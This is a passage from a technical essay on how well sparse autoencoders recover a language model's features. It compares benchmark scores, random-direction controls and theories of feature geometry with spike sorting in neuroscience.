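| Features present | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| B only | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
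| Both | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

A classifier that reports A whenever the sum exceeds 1 is always right, but neither latent has a similarity above 0.71 with A or B. Similarly, an experimenter might be able to use badly sorted units to tell what an animal saw.

Probing accuracy tracked the match more closely with one or four latents than with 16. The rank correlation across the SAEs was 0.70 with one latent, 0.76 with four and 0.49 with 16. Another SAEBench score, which measures how well removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier, did much worse. It was higher for 11 of the 35 trained SAEs than for an artificial one built from the true features. Chanin did not audit SAEBench's absorption score, so the reliability of the absorption rates that researchers use to compare designs is still unknown.

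### What random directions can score

On real language models, researchers can test a score by applying it to an SAE that should fail. Korznikov and colleagues did this by restricting what an SAE could learn. One version had its decoder directions fixed at random values throughout training, and another had its encoder fixed in the same way. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

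To measure interpretability, one language model described a latent from passages that activated it strongly, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate it. Half of the new passages did, so guessing would score 0.50. The paper's summary gives 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. This close result comes from the soft-frozen version, which scores 0.88 in the detailed results. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

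The table gives other results for Batch TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The probing results use a single latent, and the editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a city or person without altering other facts.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
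| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A soft-frozen latent can easily align partially with a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it has essentially no chance of lining up with one, because a random starting direction almost never lies close enough, but this is true only of exact alignment. A direction made of 0.8 times the random start and 0.6 times any feature perpendicular to it has length 1 and satisfies the rule. Its similarity to the feature is 0.6, which is within the range of average matches that Chanin found for fully trained SAEs on synthetic data. The soft-frozen result therefore doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

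The fully frozen decoder is a stricter test. It lowered the editing score substantially but hardly changed the probing score. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than restricted ones on probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on editing in 20. Training usually helps, but on some measures it helps so little that a good score is weak evidence that the features are correct.

In a simpler control that explains part of the problem, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public Gemma SAE, so every latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and probing accuracy was essentially unchanged, because neither test uses the decoder. The editing score, which depends on the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with entirely random weights still scored 0.694 for interpretability.

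Shuffling a spike sorter's templates after sorting would do little harm, because experimenters mainly want the spike times. Researchers use an SAE latent's direction to change the model's behaviour, so shuffling directions among latents would be a serious problem.

UnitMatch had a more informative control, in which it found almost no matches after experimenters reinserted the probe. The chess model with random weights was a similarly clear control, with a reconstruction score of 0.01 compared with 0.85 for the trained model. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence supports nothing stronger.

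### Whether features have one correct list

Better tests would still need a definition of the right answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hold that the main fault lies in the design and training of SAEs. SAEs fail even in SynthSAEBench, where every feature is a direction, so these failures can't be due to a common explanation for poor results on language models, that features may not really be directions. The large gap between TopK and Batch TopK on identical data also suggests that some failures come from the training method and that a better method could fix them.

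Theory offers some support for a single correct list. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) combines two mathematical results. The first implies that a network trained to classify its inputs represents the underlying variables as a weighted sum of directions. The second implies that if few variables are active at once, a sparse code can recover them, though not their order. In one example, adding an image model's activations for an elephant to those for a pink ball gives roughly its activations for a picture of both.

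The theory makes three strong assumptions: the data come from a definite set of variables, all of these variables matter for the network's task, and training reaches the best possible solution. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the first is controversial.

SynthSAEBench shows that SAEs fail even under favourable conditions, but it cannot show that these assumptions hold in a language model. An SAE's failure on a real model is therefore not evidence for or against the model's features being directions. The features could fail to be directions, and the SAE could also have the faults seen on the benchmark.

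Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs can find one correct list of features. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). When they compared dictionary sizes, small dictionaries were incomplete and large ones were not atomic. No size they tested avoided both problems, so they recommend choosing the size that best suits the task.

That is a strong argument against treating any one SAE's latents as the model's features. It is a weaker argument that no correct list of features exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain about that. Different spike sorters can return different lists of units from the same recording, but this doesn't cast doubt on the existence of the neurons.

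Evidence from the model itself would strengthen the case against a single correct list of features. In the earlier example of colours and shapes, a list of six properties and a list of nine combinations both describe the data exactly. If one part of a model used "blue" and another used "blue square", both would be features, so neither list would be the only correct one. Spike sorting does not have this problem, because two neurons never combine to make a third.

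A third view is that a latent's single direction cannot represent some features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of weekdays and months, and shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to do arithmetic with days and months. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, each is about 51 degrees from the next, and adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees. This requires a second direction, because Tuesday and Sunday both have a strength of 0.62 along Monday's direction and cannot be told apart by that direction alone.

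This evidence is stronger than evidence from a probe because it concerns how the models use the circle. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circular shape, using 49,678 passages of ordinary text that end in a weekday. An activation between Monday and Tuesday might represent an intermediate time, or the surrounding text might have shifted the activations for all seven days together. To distinguish these explanations, the paper replaces the last word of each passage with every weekday in turn and compares the seven results. If the days are seven separate spokes, seven latents would be the right number and not a sign of splitting.

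A feature can also be too common for an SAE. Sparsity penalties rely on most features being absent from most inputs, so a feature that is nearly always present, such as the position of a word in the text, incurs the penalty almost every time. SynthSAEBench does not test this case, because none of its features occurs on more than about 40% of inputs. It also has no curved features.

These views rest on different features, so they conflict less than they seem to. First letters have clear directions and known answers, so missing them is an error that better training might fix. Weekdays may need more than one direction per feature, however well the SAE is trained. For base64 text, the right number of latents may depend on which of the model's distinctions a researcher wants to study.

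### When the model itself merges features

Researchers may also mark a latent wrong for being faithful to the model. Suppose a model stores two features with strengths f₁ and f₂ along directions w₁ and w₂, so that together they contribute

f₁w₁ + f₂w₂

to its activations. If the two features nearly always occur together in the training text, the model gains little by keeping them apart and may use the same direction w for both. The contribution is then (f₁ + f₂)w, and in general no method can recover the two strengths from it. An SAE with one latent for the pair would be correct, but a reference list with two features would count that latent as composite.

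Models do not keep everything in their data. Bal's small network, for example, dropped some of the features in its data. A list of the input's properties is therefore not necessarily a list of the model's features.

Two neurons can also produce identical spikes on every electrode, in which case no sorter could separate them. They are still two cells, and an electrode placed elsewhere might record a difference. A language model's activations are what the next layer receives, not a partial view of something else, so two features that are identical in the activations are identical for the model at that point. They might still differ at another word or in another layer.

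Researchers can check whether the model itself merges two features by training a probe to distinguish inputs that contain only one from inputs that contain only the other. If the probe succeeds, the activations keep the features separate, and a latent that merges them loses information. Chanin and colleagues' work on hedging points to such losses in Gemma. Synthetic benchmarks don't need this check, because researchers build the activations directly from the features, without a model that could merge them.

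### A paired recording for a latent

To have the nearest equivalent of a paired recording for a latent, researchers would need to know when a feature is present without relying on the SAE, and they would need evidence that the model uses that feature. Synthetic activations and the chess test meet only the first condition. No model uses the synthetic activations, and the chess test's scores do not measure whether the model uses each property.

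The first-letter task comes closest to the ground truth that a paired recording provides in spike sorting. Spelling gives the correct label for each word, and removing latents showed that the model used the first-letter information. But the task covers only 26 features, and spelling does not determine how many latents each letter should have. Chanin and colleagues had to choose a threshold for accepting more than one latent per letter, whereas a paired recording shows that its neuron is a single cell without any such threshold.

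Arithmetic with weekdays is another candidate for ground truth. The question names the day, the correct answer is known, and there is evidence that the models use their representation of the days. It would be a particularly good test of SAEs that group several directions, such as Jerpelea and Ananthram's blocks. Researchers would first have to determine whether the days form a ring or spokes.

None of these studies tried a test modeled on hybrid recordings. Researchers could add a known direction to a language model's real activations at chosen words, train an SAE on the result, and check whether it finds the direction. They would know exactly when the feature was present, and the activations would otherwise keep their natural structure. To test for absorption, they could add a second direction at only some of the words that have the first. As with added spikes, they could add only a few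 directions at a time without changing the data, and the model would not have learned to use them.

Any such collection would favour features that are easy to list. Paired recordings are also selective, and some from awake animals later suggested that earlier tests had overstated how well sorters perform. SAEs that pass tests on spelling and weekdays could similarly do worse on features such as deception, where researchers disagree about which cases count.
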